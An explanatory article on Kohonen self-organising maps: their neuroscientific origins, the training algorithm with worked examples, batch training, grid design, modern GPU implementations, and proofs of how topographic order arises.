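# Kohonen self-organising maps and how far unsupervised self-organisation can produce structured, capable representations

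## What did Kohonen set out to explain, and what counts as self-organisation?

A self-organising map (SOM) is an artificial neural network that arranges data on a grid so that similar items end up close together. Teuvo Kohonen (1934–2021), a Finnish computer scientist at the Helsinki University of Technology, introduced it in 1981 and 1982. The network consists of simple units at fixed positions on the grid, and every unit receives every input. The unit that best matches an input wins, and it and its neighbours change slightly to match that input better. After many inputs, neighbouring units respond to similar things, even though the inputs had no labels.

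Engineers have mostly used Kohonen's map to sort and display large data sets, but Kohonen himself started with the brain. From the beginning, the method has been tied to a larger idea, that self-organisation without a teacher could account for a good part of what brains and intelligent machines do.

### Vectors, units and ways of learning

A vector is a list of numbers. A photograph can become a vector of pixel brightnesses, and a document a vector of word counts. Any two vectors of the same length have a distance between them, so a program can treat closer vectors as more similar. How well distance reflects similarity depends on which numbers go into the vectors. Kohonen (2013), in *Essentials of the self-organizing map*, warned that raw pixels usually make poor inputs, because moving, turning or relighting an object changes them so much that direct comparison makes no sense. The remedy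 is to extract features that stay the same under such changes and use those as the map's input.

A unit is a very simplified nerve cell. It holds a number, called a weight, for each number in the input, and these weights form its weight vector. The closer the input is to the weight vector, the better the unit matches the input. Learning means changing the weights.

In supervised learning, each training example comes with a label giving the right answer, and the network changes to reduce the difference between its output and that answer. If the network has several layers, training must also solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out which internal weights to change when the output is wrong. Backpropagation solves it by calculating backwards from the overall error, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed. Unsupervised learning uses only the inputs. Self-supervised learning,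 which trains today's large language models, also needs no human labels, but it takes its targets from the data (for example, by hiding the next word and predicting it) and normally uses backpropagation on the resulting error.

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one cell takes part in making another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Hebb's rule is local because it depends only on the activity of those two cells. Kohonen (1982), in *Self-Organized Formation of Topologically Correct Feature Maps*, objected that in its simple form the rule can only strengthen connections, and that even background activity would change them. He preferred to hold the total strength of a cell's connections roughly constant, so that when one connection grows stronger, the others weaken.

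In competitive learning, only the units that respond most strongly to an input learn from it, so different units come to specialise in different inputs. If their neighbours do not learn too, the method closely resembles vector quantisation, an older signal-processing technique that represents a large body of data by a small set of typical examples. Kohonen's map also puts those examples in order, which vector quantisation does not do.

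A linear probe is another tool for measuring what a network has learned. A researcher freezes the network, records its responses to labelled examples and uses the labels to train only a simple classifier on those responses. If the classifier does well, the responses contain the information needed to predict the labels in an easily usable form.

### Maps in the brain

Neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring places in the visual cortex. Neighbouring patches of skin do the same in the cortex that handles touch, and the auditory cortex is arranged in order of sound frequency. Neuroscientists call these retinotopic, somatotopic and tonotopic maps.

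In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to bars or edges at one particular angle. Cells stacked in a column through the cortex share the same preferred angle, and neighbouring columns tend to prefer similar ones. An angle is a property of the stimulus and has no location on the retina, so the cortex appeared to be mapping something more abstract than the surface of a sense organ.

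Linsker (1990), in *Perceptual Neural Organization*, described two extremes for how such wiring could arise. Under explicit specification, a pattern copies an existing one, as in Roger Sperry's theory that every cell carries a chemical address. This leaves the origin of the addresses unexplained. Under self-organisation, an initially uniform structure develops a pattern because each element changes in small steps by simple rules. These rules are typically local, so each change depends on the state of only a few other elements. Linsker thought that real topographic maps involve both.

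Theorists in the 1970s had reasons to doubt that genes hold a full blueprint for the brain's wiring. Von der Malsburg (1973), in *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex*, gave three. Specifying which cell each nerve fibre should contact would take an immense amount of genetic information. Experiments on kittens had shown that early visual experience alters what cortical cells respond to. And later stages of the brain have to cope with unforeseeable situations. Von der Malsburg and Singer pointed out that the cerebral cortex alone has on the order of a hundred trillion synapses, far too many for genes to specify individually. This is a strong argument against a blueprint that lists each connection, but a much weaker one against a genetic recipe, because a short rule such as "excite your near neighbours" takes very little genetic information to encode. The self-organising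 models themselves relied on rules of that sort.

### The models before Kohonen

Von der Malsburg's own model shows how much such a rule contributes. He simulated a small sheet of cortex with 169 excitatory and 169 inhibitory cells. Nineteen fibres from a model retina each connected to every excitatory cell, with initially random strengths. An active excitatory cell excited its immediate neighbours, and inhibition reached the cells one step further out. The stimuli were nine bars at different angles, each switching on seven of the nineteen fibres. After each bar, the connection from an active fibre to a firing cell grew in proportion to both signals. The program then rescaled the connections into that cell to restore their fixed total.

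Before learning, 87 of the 169 excitatory cells responded to a single range of angles, 70 responded to two or more separate ranges, and 12 never fired. After 100 rounds of all nine bars, 147 cells responded to a single range, one responded to several, and 21 never fired. Cells with the same or similar preferences lay in clusters, much like the columns Hubel and Wiesel had found.

Learning made the cells much more selective, but about half of them had some preference before it began. Bars at neighbouring angles share fibres, which biases even random connections, and the fixed wiring within the sheet already made cells fire in groups. Von der Malsburg also noted that the bars' shape did not affect the result. Because every fibre reached every cell, only the overlap between stimuli mattered. Smells or words with the same pattern of overlap would have worked equally well, and Kohonen later generalised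 a very similar idea.

Willshaw and von der Malsburg (1976) studied a different problem, how one sheet of cells comes to project onto another so that neighbours connect to neighbours, in *How Patterned Neural Connections Can Be Set Up by Self-Organization*. In Linsker's description of the mechanism, a small spot of activity appears somewhere on the source sheet, and interactions within the target sheet confine the target's response to one small region. Connections between the active source cells and the active target cells grow, and others shrink to compensate. After many spots in many places, nearby source cells have their strongest connections to nearby target cells. These rules don't determine the map's orientation, but a slight bias in the starting connections can. In Willshaw and von der Malsburg's simulations, the orientation was fixed in the earliest stages. Separate regions may also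 organise on their own and then fail to fit together. One way to prevent this is to let the map begin in a single region and spread from there.

Shun-ichi Amari supplied the mathematics by treating the sheet as a continuous field of nerve tissue and asking which arrangements of connections would be stable under learning. In *Heaviside World* (Amari, 2014), he placed this work, including a 1980 paper, between Willshaw and von der Malsburg's model and what he called Kohonen's "engineering model". Depending on the conditions, Amari's field settles into a smooth map or breaks up into blocks that resemble cortical columns. *Self-organization and pattern dynamics in neural nets and fields* (Amari, 1981) also reported a proof that such a net can form a detector for every signal in its environment.

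Kohonen was not much impressed with these earlier models as practical tools. In 2013 he wrote that their maps formed in small patches with random jumps between them, and that the models could not handle large networks or high-dimensional inputs. He was judging his competitors, and his complaint about patches is too general, since Amari's analysis includes a smooth map among the stable outcomes. In his view, the early models lacked a control signal to determine which connections could change without itself adding to the cells' activity, a role that chemical messengers might play in real tissue.

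The field was small. According to the Finnish Academy of Science and Letters (2022), most neuroscientists of the 1970s dismissed such models as too crude, and computer scientists often found them too simple to solve basic problems.

### What the 1982 paper claimed

Kohonen reduced the process to two steps. A cluster of activity forms around the unit that responds most strongly, and the units in that cluster adjust their weights towards the input. Kohonen found that how the cluster forms does not matter, as long as it has the right shape. A program can therefore find the most responsive unit and its neighbours directly, without simulating the cells.

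This simplification made the method general. Willshaw and von der Malsburg had mapped positions to positions, but Kohonen claimed his method could produce ordered maps for signals of any modality and at any level of abstraction, including "completely abstract or conceptual items". In one demonstration, ten units in a row each received five signals, picked at random from twenty randomly tuned filters. He then fed in tones of random frequency. After 2,000 steps, all but the tenth unit had arranged themselves from low to high frequency. A second run of 3,500 steps produced a row ordered from high to low. Kohonen saw a striking resemblance to the tonotopic maps of mammals, including in the amount of disorder.

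Kohonen then suggested, much more boldly, that if the ability to form maps existed throughout the brain, some areas could create and order cells for high-level features, which would explain the brain's "power to operate on semantic items". He thought the old question of how symbols for concepts could form automatically was open again, after most models of problem solving and knowledge had skipped it.

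The paper's simulations used tones and points in three-dimensional space as inputs, and none involved concepts. The general claim also requires that the items already have signals or feature values in a space where some notion of order or distance makes sense. Tones meet this condition easily, but meeting it for concepts may be most of the task, since a system that already describes "dog" and "wolf" by nearby vectors has solved much of the problem before the map starts to form.

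Kohonen saw good reasons to think that the brain's "basic state of readiness" is often set genetically. He also held that sensory experience can significantly affect the organisation that follows, and sometimes determine it completely.

### Three meanings of "unsupervised self-organisation"

The term "self-organisation" is older than Kohonen's map. *Theory of Self-Organizing Nerve Nets* (Amari, 1979) used it for the process that forms categories, feature extractors and memories searchable by content. The term can stand for three separate claims, and one may be true of a system when another is not.

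**Learning without labels.** The SOM learns entirely without labels. As Honkela writes in *Description of Kohonen's Self-Organizing Map*, no teacher defines the correct output for an input. A user can label the units afterwards, for instance by giving each one the class of the inputs that most often select it, but this does not change the weights.

**Learning without a global error signal.** The SOM largely meets this criterion. It does not compare outputs with targets or send errors back through layers. Each unit learns using only the input, its own weights and its position relative to the winner. But finding the winner requires a comparison across the whole sheet. Kohonen proposed that cells could do this among themselves through short-range excitation and longer-range inhibition, and he simulated clusters of activity forming this way. However, in what he considered perhaps the simplest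 physical version of the model, every unit's threshold depended on the largest excitation anywhere in the array. This is a global signal, though a far simpler one than backpropagation requires.

The SOM is not self-organising in the sense of learning without built-in structure. Its designer chooses the grid and its number of dimensions, the similarity measure, the features that describe the input, and the neighbourhood function, which sets how strongly each unit changes according to its distance from the winner. The data then determine what goes where on the grid. The designer's choices affect the result. When the range of interaction between units was too short, Kohonen's weight vectors could bunch up on a ring, and when it was too long they all drifted towards the same value.

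The basic training of large language models needs no human labels, but a single overall error drives every change in their weights, and their designers build in a good deal of structure. Their success is therefore good evidence for learning without labels, but little evidence about what local rules can do.

### "Structured" and "capable"

A representation is the pattern of responses that an input produces in a system. Representations are structured if their geometry reflects relations in the data, so that similar inputs have representations closer together than dissimilar inputs do. In a SOM, the geometry of the grid matters most, and the grid has topographic order when nearby units respond to similar inputs.

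A representation is capable if it supports recognition, prediction, language or action. A linear probe is an easy way to test recognition. Testing the others requires connecting the representation to a system that predicts, speaks or moves, and measuring how well that system performs.

Spatial order and capability do not guarantee each other. Kohonen's row of ten units was almost perfectly ordered but could only indicate the pitch of a tone. Conversely, an ordinary deep network that recognises photographs gives exactly the same answers if the units within one layer are shuffled and each unit keeps its connections, so the units' positions contribute nothing to its skill. The shuffle also preserves the distances between the network's response vectors, and those distances may contribute a great deal.

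## How does a self-organising map learn, step by step?

Each unit in a SOM has a fixed place on the grid, which affects what the unit learns. Training changes only the unit's weight vector, by repeating a short calculation thousands of times.

### One training step

Let $x$ be an input of $n$ numbers and $m_i$ the weight vector of unit $i$. At step $t$ the program picks an input $x(t)$ from the data and finds $c$, the number of the winning unit:

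$$c = \arg\min_i \lVert x(t) - m_i(t) \rVert$$

The double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance, calculated by subtracting the two vectors number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. "Arg min" gives the unit $i$ for which this distance is smallest.

The program then moves the winner and its neighbours towards the input:

$$m_i(t+1) = m_i(t) + h_{ci}(t)\,[x(t) - m_i(t)]$$

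The bracket holds the gap between the input and the unit's weight vector. The neighbourhood function $h_{ci}(t)$ sets the fraction of that gap that unit $i$ closes at this step. At 0 the unit stays where it is, and at 1 it would become a copy of the input. A common choice, according to Kohonen, is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve:

$$h_{ci}(t) = \alpha(t)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ci}^2}{2\sigma(t)^2}\right)$$

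Here $d_{ci}$ is the grid distance between unit $i$ and the winner. The learning rate $\alpha(t)$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its gap that the winner closes. The radius $\sigma(t)$ sets how quickly this fraction shrinks for units farther from the winner. With a radius of two grid steps, the fraction is 88% of the winner's for an adjacent unit and 14% for a unit four steps away. With a radius of half a step, it is 14% for an adjacent unit and almost zero for a unit two steps away.

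The two formulas use different distances. The winner depends on the distance between the input and each unit's weight vector, but how far each unit moves depends on its distance from the winner on the grid. Units at opposite corners therefore hardly affect each other even if their weight vectors are nearly identical, while adjacent units move towards the same inputs even if their vectors are very different.

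The update can also be interpreted biologically. The textbook chapter *Kohonen's Network Model* splits it into two terms. The first, $h_{ci}x$, is Hebb's rule. The second, $-h_{ci}m_i$, weakens an active cell's connections in proportion to their strength, which provides the offset to Hebb's rule that Kohonen found missing.

### Shrinking the radius

The learning rate and the radius both fall during training. Kohonen advised starting with a radius of about half the grid's diameter and reducing it to a fraction of that over roughly 1,000 steps, though the exact shape of the decline matters little. Topographic order develops in this first phase, while each input still adjusts units across a large part of the grid. A fine-tuning phase follows, with about ten times as many steps, in which small groups of units become tuned to different parts of the data.

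One simulation in *Kohonen's Network Model* has 1,600 units in a 40 × 40 grid. A sound source moves around an area, and the network receives only the loudness at two microphones. At first, each unit responds most strongly to a random location. After 100 sounds, neighbouring units respond most strongly to roughly neighbouring locations, though they cover the area very unevenly. After 40,000 sounds, the grid covers it well. If the learning rate and radius fall too fast, the weights stop changing before the map has formed, and if they fall too slowly, training takes longer than necessary.

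Kohonen warned that the radius must never reach zero, because the process then "loses its ordering power". Only the winner would move, as in plain competitive learning. He advised keeping the radius above half the grid spacing. At half the spacing, the Gaussian curve still gives adjacent units about a seventh of the winner's learning rate. For very large grids, he suggested a final radius of around 5% of the shorter side.

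### Three units in a row

A small example shows the effect of the neighbourhood. Three units in a row have one weight each: 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. They are out of order because the middle unit has the highest weight. We present the input 0.2 three times. Each time, the winner moves halfway to the input, a direct neighbour moves a quarter of the way, and a unit two places away does not move.

| Input 0.2 | Distances to units 1, 2, 3 | Unit 1 (winner) | Unit 2 (neighbour) | Unit 3 |
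|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| First time | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.25 | 0.8 − ¼ × 0.6 = 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Second time | 0.05, 0.45, 0.3 | 0.25 − ½ × 0.05 = 0.225 | 0.65 − ¼ × 0.45 = 0.5375 | 0.5 |
| Third time | 0.025, 0.3375, 0.3 | 0.225 − ½ × 0.025 = 0.2125 | 0.5375 − ¼ × 0.3375 = 0.453125 | 0.5 |

The weights are now 0.2125, 0.453 and 0.5, in rising order. Unit 2 never won, and its weight moved into order only because it sits next to a unit that did. If the winner alone had learned, the weights would have been 0.2125, 0.8 and 0.5, still out of order.

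The choice of input helped the map become ordered. If the input had been 0.9, unit 2 would have won every time and stayed the highest of the three, no matter how long training continued. A map needs varied inputs to order itself, and mathematicians have proved that it will do so for only some simple cases.

### The original rule of 1982

In his first version, Kohonen measured how well a unit matched the input by taking the dot product of the input and the unit's weight vector, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The unit with the largest dot product won. The program then added the same small multiple of the input to the weight vectors of the winner and its eight nearest neighbours on a square grid, and rescaled those vectors to length one. The multiple shrank over time, for example in proportion to $1/t$.

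Without the rescaling, a unit with a very long weight vector could win for inputs it matched badly. With it, the dot product and the distance pick the same winner, provided the inputs all have the same length too. This follows from expanding the squared distance:

$$\lVert x - m_i \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert m_i \rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot m_i$$

If the first two terms are the same for every unit, the unit with the largest dot product also has the smallest distance. The later rule works with vectors of any length, so they don't need rescaling.

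One simulation in Kohonen's 1982 paper shows why it helps to shrink the neighbourhood radius steadily during learning, although the paper itself doesn't do this. Kohonen extended learning to the 16 units surrounding the usual nine, at a quarter of the nine's learning rate. The map became ordered faster and more reliably, though he thought the final result was "perhaps not as good as before". Shrinking the neighbourhood during learning combines the quick ordering of a large neighbourhood with the closer fit of a small one.

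### Training on all the data at once

By 2013 Kohonen was recommending the batch version of the algorithm for all practical work. He said he had set up the stepwise rule only for theoretical reasons and for comparison with other models.

The batch version starts from what a finished map must look like. Once the weights have settled, the pulls on each unit from all the inputs must cancel out on average. That can happen only if each weight vector is a weighted average of the inputs:

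$$m_i = \frac{\sum_t h_{ci}\,x(t)}{\sum_t h_{ci}}$$

where $c$ is the winner for input $x(t)$. Nobody can solve this directly, because the winners depend on the weight vectors that the formula is supposed to deliver. The program therefore alternates. It assigns every input to its winner while the weights stay fixed, then replaces all the weight vectors at once with the averages, and repeats. The weights usually stop changing after a few passes, or a few dozen.

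The same three units can illustrate it. Let the data be 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and let a unit count its own inputs fully and those of a direct neighbour at half weight. With starting weights of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, unit 1 wins 0.1 and 0.2, unit 2 wins 0.9 and unit 3 wins 0.6. The averages are:

- Unit 1: (0.1 + 0.2 + ½ × 0.9) / 2.5 = 0.30
- Unit 2: (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.2 + 0.9 + ½ × 0.6) / 2.5 = 0.54
- Unit 3: (0.6 + ½ × 0.9) / 1.5 = 0.70

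After one pass, the row is in order. On the second pass, input 0.6 goes to unit 2 and input 0.9 to unit 3, and the weights become 0.24, 0.48 and 0.80. The third pass assigns every input to the same unit as the second, so the weights don't change.

If each unit averaged only its own inputs, the first pass would give weights of 0.15, 0.9 and 0.6, which would not change after that. This is k-means, a standard way of sorting data into groups. Its weights fit the four inputs more closely than the map's do, but they stay out of order.

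Kohonen preferred the batch version because it has no learning rate to choose, settles about ten times faster, and is less likely to go wrong. It also works for data that are not vectors, such as protein sequences, as long as some measure of distance exists. For such data, the program replaces the average with the "generalised median", the item with the smallest total distance to the others.

Not everyone has followed this advice. The astronomy paper *Self-Organizing Maps for the Exploration and Classification of X-Ray Sources* (2026) still describes its training with the stepwise formula. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps* (Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion, 2025) describes VSOM, a 2018 program that speeds up the stepwise rule with vector and matrix operations, and reports that it ran faster than a batch program and produced better maps.

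### Choosing the starting weights

The simplest way to start is to give every unit random weights. Kohonen did this to demonstrate that order can arise from disorder, but for practical work he recommended starting from the data's two main principal components. The first is the direction in which the data vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it. Together they define a plane through the data, and the program spreads the grid evenly over that plane, so neighbouring units have similar weights from the beginning. Kohonen wrote that a good start can speed up training by orders of magnitude.

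Amos (2026), in *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps*, found a much smaller benefit when training maps of medical articles from both kinds of start. The two starts needed almost the same number of passes and produced maps that fitted new articles equally well, because the radius shrank on the same fixed timetable. The ordered start helped when Amos also halved the initial radius, which saved a few passes and reduced the error by about 1%. With random weights, the same change made the maps worse. So an ordered start saves time mainly if the user also shortens the ordering phase.

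Only the random start tests whether a map can organise itself, because the other start uses a standard statistical calculation to put the units in order before training. Training then bends and refines that arrangement.

### Grid shape and size

Most SOMs use a flat grid of squares or hexagons. Kohonen preferred hexagons because they give each unit six equally distant neighbours. He also advised making the grid oblong, with sides roughly in proportion to the data's spread along its two main components. Some programs join opposite edges to form a doughnut-shaped surface (a torus), so that no unit lies at a border. Kohonen thought this suited cyclic data. A three-dimensional grid can represent more complex relationships, but Guérin and colleagues point out that it is harder to visualise and needs many more units.

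Other methods do not use a fixed grid. Growing maps start small and add units during training where the existing ones fit the data badly. Neural gas, which Thomas Martinetz and Klaus Schulten introduced in 1991, has no grid and updates each unit according to its rank in closeness to the input. Kohonen objected that the arbitrary branching rules of growing maps produce arbitrary structures, and that a regular grid is easier to read.

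In *FloatSOM*, Xu, Klamt and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the neighbourhood during training by linking units whose weight vectors were close together. Across 14 data sets, their best version had a lower quantisation error than a hexagonal grid, meaning that inputs lay closer to their winners' weight vectors. However, a regular grid can serve as a flat picture of the data because its neighbours are fixed before training, and links that follow the weight vectors do not automatically provide such a picture. The links also take time to compute, and with 4,096 units, training took 27 times as long as on the hexagonal grid.

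Kohonen offered no formula for the number of units. Typical maps have from a few dozen to a few hundred, and users have to try a size and look at the result. If they want to count how many inputs fall on each unit, his "very coarse" rule of thumb was about 50 inputs per unit on average, or about 200 units for 10,000 inputs. More units show finer detail, but fewer inputs fall on each one.

The number of units varies widely in practice. *Morpho-Spectral Projection Analysis (MSPA) for Plant Spectroscopy* (2026) used 100 units for data sets of more than 1,600 samples and 64 for smaller ones, so a set just above that threshold had only about 16 samples per unit. Amos looked for a natural limit by training maps from 1,024 units up to about a million. The error on new articles fell by about 4% with each doubling in size and showed no sign of levelling off, so for those data, at least, the error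 alone gives no reason to stop at any particular size.

### Reading a finished map

After training, the program finds the winner for each input, and that unit's grid position becomes the input's place on the map. If there is plenty of data, each unit can be labelled with the class it wins most often. When there is less, Kohonen advised using the majority class among the labelled inputs nearest to the unit's weight vector, usually between half a dozen and a hundred of them. A new input then gets the label of its winner.

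A hit map shows how many inputs each unit wins. In the batch example, the counts are 2, 1 and 1. Users can also colour the grid by one variable in the weight vectors, such as income in a map of households, to see where it is high or low.

Alfred Ultsch's U-matrix, short for "unified distance matrix", shows how different neighbouring units are from each other, which none of these pictures show. On the grid all neighbours sit one step apart, however much their weights differ. For each pair of neighbours, the program computes the distance between their weight vectors and draws it as a shade, usually darker for larger distances. Groups of similar units then appear as light areas separated by dark lines. In the batch example, the final weights of 0.24, 0.48 and 0.80 give distances of 0.24 and 0.32, so the darker line runs between units 2 and 3.

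### How large maps are computed now

Finding the winners takes nearly all the computation, because the program must compare every input with every unit on every pass. In the batch version these comparisons are independent, so graphics processors (GPUs) can do many at once.

MiniSom, a small and widely used Python library, normally updates the map one input at a time. *torchsom* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library that processes inputs in batches and can run on GPUs. In its benchmark, a map of 375 units was trained on 16,000 artificial data points with 300 features each. MiniSom's standard routine took 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, while torchsom took 23 seconds on the same processor and 13 seconds on a GPU. MiniSom's optional batch routine took about four and a half minutes, so batch updating explains only part of torchsom's speedup.

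FloatSOM spreads the work over several GPUs and can read data from disk when the dataset does not fit in memory. Xu and colleagues used it on eight GPUs to train 1,024 units on a billion data points in just over six minutes. The points were random numbers and the run had only ten passes, so it measured speed but not the quality of the map.

Amos built what he believed was the largest SOM so far, with 1,048,576 units. He trained it on a single GPU in just under ten hours, using 26.9 million medical articles, each represented by which of 30,766 subject headings it had. After training, a fifth of the units were not the best match for any article. Kohonen's group had built a map of about a million units in 2000, but they trained a smaller map first and then added new units between the existing ones.

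To update so many units quickly, Amos treated the batch step as blurring an image. For each unit, the program sums and counts the inputs that the unit has won. It blurs the sums and the counts across the grid, then divides the blurred sums by the blurred counts to get the weighted averages. The blur he used takes the same time however wide the neighbourhood is.

He also compared this blur with an ordinary Gaussian neighbourhood in a second program. On a map of 16,384 units, the Gaussian gave 21% of articles best and second-best units that were not adjacent, a sign of poor topographic order. The blur reduced this to 3% but raised the quantisation error by 9%, probably because it never becomes narrower than about one and a half grid steps, so neighbours keep pulling each other together until training ends.

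## Why does local competition produce global order?

Each training step changes only the winner and the units near it, and nothing in the rule refers to the layout of the whole sheet. Yet the finished map is usually ordered from edge to edge. Kohonen gave an informal explanation in 1982. Mathematicians have since proved that order must appear in the simplest case, a single row of units learning single numbers, but they have proved much less about the two-dimensional sheets that people use in practice.

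### Kohonen's argument

Every update pulls a group of neighbouring units towards the same input, which makes their weight vectors more alike. On average, this increases order within each small patch of the sheet. The patches overlap because every unit belongs to the neighbourhoods of the units around it. If two adjacent patches settled into mismatched arrangements, the units between them would keep receiving conflicting corrections. Kohonen concluded that the changes in individual units can be compatible only if the whole sheet becomes ordered. The borders of the sheet then determine how the map fits onto it, much as boundary conditions select one solution of a differential equation.

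This is a better explanation of why an ordered sheet stays ordered than of how a disordered one becomes ordered. Suppose the weights in a row rise from the left end to the middle and then fall again. Neighbouring units have similar weights all along the row, but the row is folded in two, and the argument does not show that further inputs will straighten it.

Kohonen relied on simulations to show that local competition can produce global order. In one, he used the three coordinates of random points on a patch of a sphere's surface as inputs and gave the units random starting weights. He plotted each unit's weight vector as a point and joined the points of adjacent units with lines. Over 10,000 steps, the tangle of lines opened out into a regular net. A square sheet of units can settle in eight equally likely orientations (four rotations and their mirror images), and Kohonen suggested giving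 a few "seed" units fixed weights to select one orientation.

### How ordering fails

Kohonen described three ways the process can go wrong, all of which depend on how the units interact, though he did not think it was particularly "brittle".

In a "pinch", the weight vectors gather on a ring instead of spreading over the area the inputs cover. This typically happens when units interact over too short a range. One input then produces several separate peaks of activity, usually at opposite edges of the sheet, so units that are far apart learn the same thing. The weight vectors may have some order around the ring, but that order does not give a meaningful map of the sheet.

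A map collapses when the interaction between units reaches too far and all the weight vectors drift towards the same value. The margin between order and collapse can be narrow. In one of Kohonen's simulations, a unit became active if its excitation came within a set distance of the strongest excitation on the sheet. The sheet became ordered with a distance of 0.05, but at about 0.1 or more, too many units learned from each input and the map collapsed.

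In "focusing", the opposite of collapse, one or a few units come to win a large share of all inputs. This usually happens because neighbours interact too weakly for the winner to pull their weights along with its own. Poor rescaling of the weight vectors can also cause it.

Kohonen also saw a milder distortion, which he called contraction. Units at the border have neighbours on only one side, so updates pull them inwards more often than outwards, and the weight vectors cover a smaller area than the inputs. He considered a modest amount of contraction useful because it makes the map line up with the edges of the sheet.

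### The proof for a row of units

The one-dimensional proof concerns a row of units, each with one weight, that receives random inputs between 0 and 1. The row is ordered if the weights only rise or only fall from one end to the other. The proof has two parts.

The first part shows that an ordered row can never become disordered. Subtracting the input from both sides of the update rule gives

$$m_i(t+1) - x = (1 - h_{ci})\,[m_i(t) - x]$$

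so each unit's gap to the input shrinks by the factor $1 - h_{ci}$. On either side of the winner in an ordered row, the units farther along also have weights farther from the input. Their gaps are larger to begin with and shrink by a smaller proportion, so no unit can overtake another. Mathematicians call the ordered states "absorbing", because the process can enter them but not leave.

The second part shows that for any disordered row, some finite run of inputs will put it in order. In the three-unit example, three presentations of 0.2 were such a run. Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten (1992), in *Self-organizing maps*, gave a recipe for rows of any length. It starts with a unit that is not at either end of the row and uses inputs close to that unit's weight until its two neighbours' weights are closer to it than any other unit's weight is. A few more well-chosen inputs put these three in order,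 with no other unit's weight between theirs. The same technique then adds one unit at a time to the ordered chain until it includes the whole row.

Random inputs will not follow the recipe exactly, but a run of inputs that comes close enough has the same effect, and the chance of drawing such a run is greater than zero. If training continues forever, such a run will occur with probability one. The row then becomes ordered and cannot lose its order afterwards.

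Marie Cottrell and Jean-Claude Fort published the first complete version of this proof in 1987. They assumed evenly spread inputs and a neighbourhood in which the winner and its two direct neighbours all move by the same fraction. They started by counting the kinks in the row, the places where the weights switch from rising to falling or back. With this neighbourhood, no update can increase the count, which suggests a way to remove the kinks one by one.

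Erwin and colleagues pointed out that several authors had wrongly applied this proof to every neighbourhood function that decreases with distance. With most such functions, including the Gaussian, the number of kinks can increase. For example, four units with weights 0.1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.59 have one kink, at unit 2. If the winner moves half of the way to the input, its neighbour a quarter, the next unit an eighth and the last a sixteenth, an input of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.1, 0.7, 0.54 and 0.56, which have kinks at units 2 and 3. Erwin and colleagues' recipe, which does not depend on counting kinks, extended the result to any decreasing neighbourhood function.

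Even this result does not cover how people train maps. Cottrell, Fort and Pagès (2007) noted in their review of the theory, *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm*, that every result assumes a neighbourhood of fixed width. The ordering proof also assumes a constant learning rate. If the rate falls towards zero, later inputs can rearrange the row less and less, and mathematicians have shown only that the row has some chance of becoming ordered in that case.

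Nevertheless, a falling learning rate makes the weights settle. Once a row is in order, its weights converge to a single final arrangement for most common input distributions if the learning rates sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. A rate of $1/t$ at step $t$ meets this condition. Cottrell and colleagues conjectured that a rate falling as slowly as $1/\ln t$ would achieve both ordering and convergence. After a million steps, that rate is still about 0.07, compared with one millionth for $1/t$.

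### Why ordering can be slow

Erwin and colleagues admitted that their proof gives "little insight" into how the map becomes ordered. The proof requires only that some run of inputs would order the map, however unlikely that run is. If a run took 50 inputs and each had a one-in-ten chance of falling in the right range, the odds against it would be $10^{50}$ to one. Maps become ordered in thousands of steps, so such lucky runs cannot be the usual reason.

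In a companion paper, *Self-organizing maps: stationary states, metastability and convergence rate* (1992), the same three researchers found that the time a row needs to become ordered can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the width and shape of the neighbourhood function. This is because some disordered arrangements are "metastable", or nearly stable. The pulls from different inputs cancel out on average, so the weights have no overall tendency to move. Single inputs still disturb the weights and eventually free the row from the arrangement, but this can take a very long time.

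Disordered states can trap the row unless the neighbourhood function's curve bulges upwards over the row's whole length, as the rounded top of a wide Gaussian does. The paper calls such functions "convex". A Gaussian therefore has a threshold width above which the traps disappear. Ordering was fastest with functions that were convex over a long range but still dropped sharply from one unit to the next.

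This supports Kohonen's advice to start with a radius of about half the grid. A wide neighbourhood removes the traps while the map is disordered, and the radius can shrink once the map is ordered.

### What changes in two dimensions

The first part of the proof fails in two dimensions because researchers have not found a set of ordered states that a map can never leave. In 1991 Z.-P. Lo and B. Bavarian published a claimed proof for any number of dimensions. They called a map ordered if units closer to the winner on the grid also had weight vectors closer to the input. Erwin and colleagues refuted the proof with a four-unit counterexample.

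Four units form a two-by-two grid, with A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row, and their weight vectors form a matching square. Suppose inputs repeatedly appear near the centre of the square, always slightly closer to A's weight vector than to D's. A wins every time. The weight vectors of B and C, A's direct neighbours, move towards the centre faster than that of D, which is diagonally opposite A on the grid. Eventually B's and C's weight vectors are closer to each other than to D's, even though B and C are direct neighbours of D on the grid and not of each other. If B and C move a quarter of the way each time and D an eighth, this takes four inputs. The proof relied on the ordered state being absorbing, but the map can leave it here.

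Lo and Bavarian also argued that a map whose weight vectors all start equal becomes ordered in a single step. Erwin and colleagues replied that such a map has no well-defined winner, and that even with the best choice of inputs it needs at least as many steps as the inputs have dimensions.

Later work explained more of the two-dimensional case. Cottrell and colleagues describe two results for a square grid with a constant learning rate, both about maps in which one coordinate of the weight vectors increases along every row and the other along every column. John Flanagan proved that a map has some chance of reaching such a state if the neighbourhood function is positive everywhere and decreases with distance. Fort and Gilles Pagès proved that the map also has some chance of leaving it when only the winner and its eight nearest neighbours learn. They also showed that when the inputs fill a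 square, no set of ordered states is absorbing for that grid or for a single row of units.

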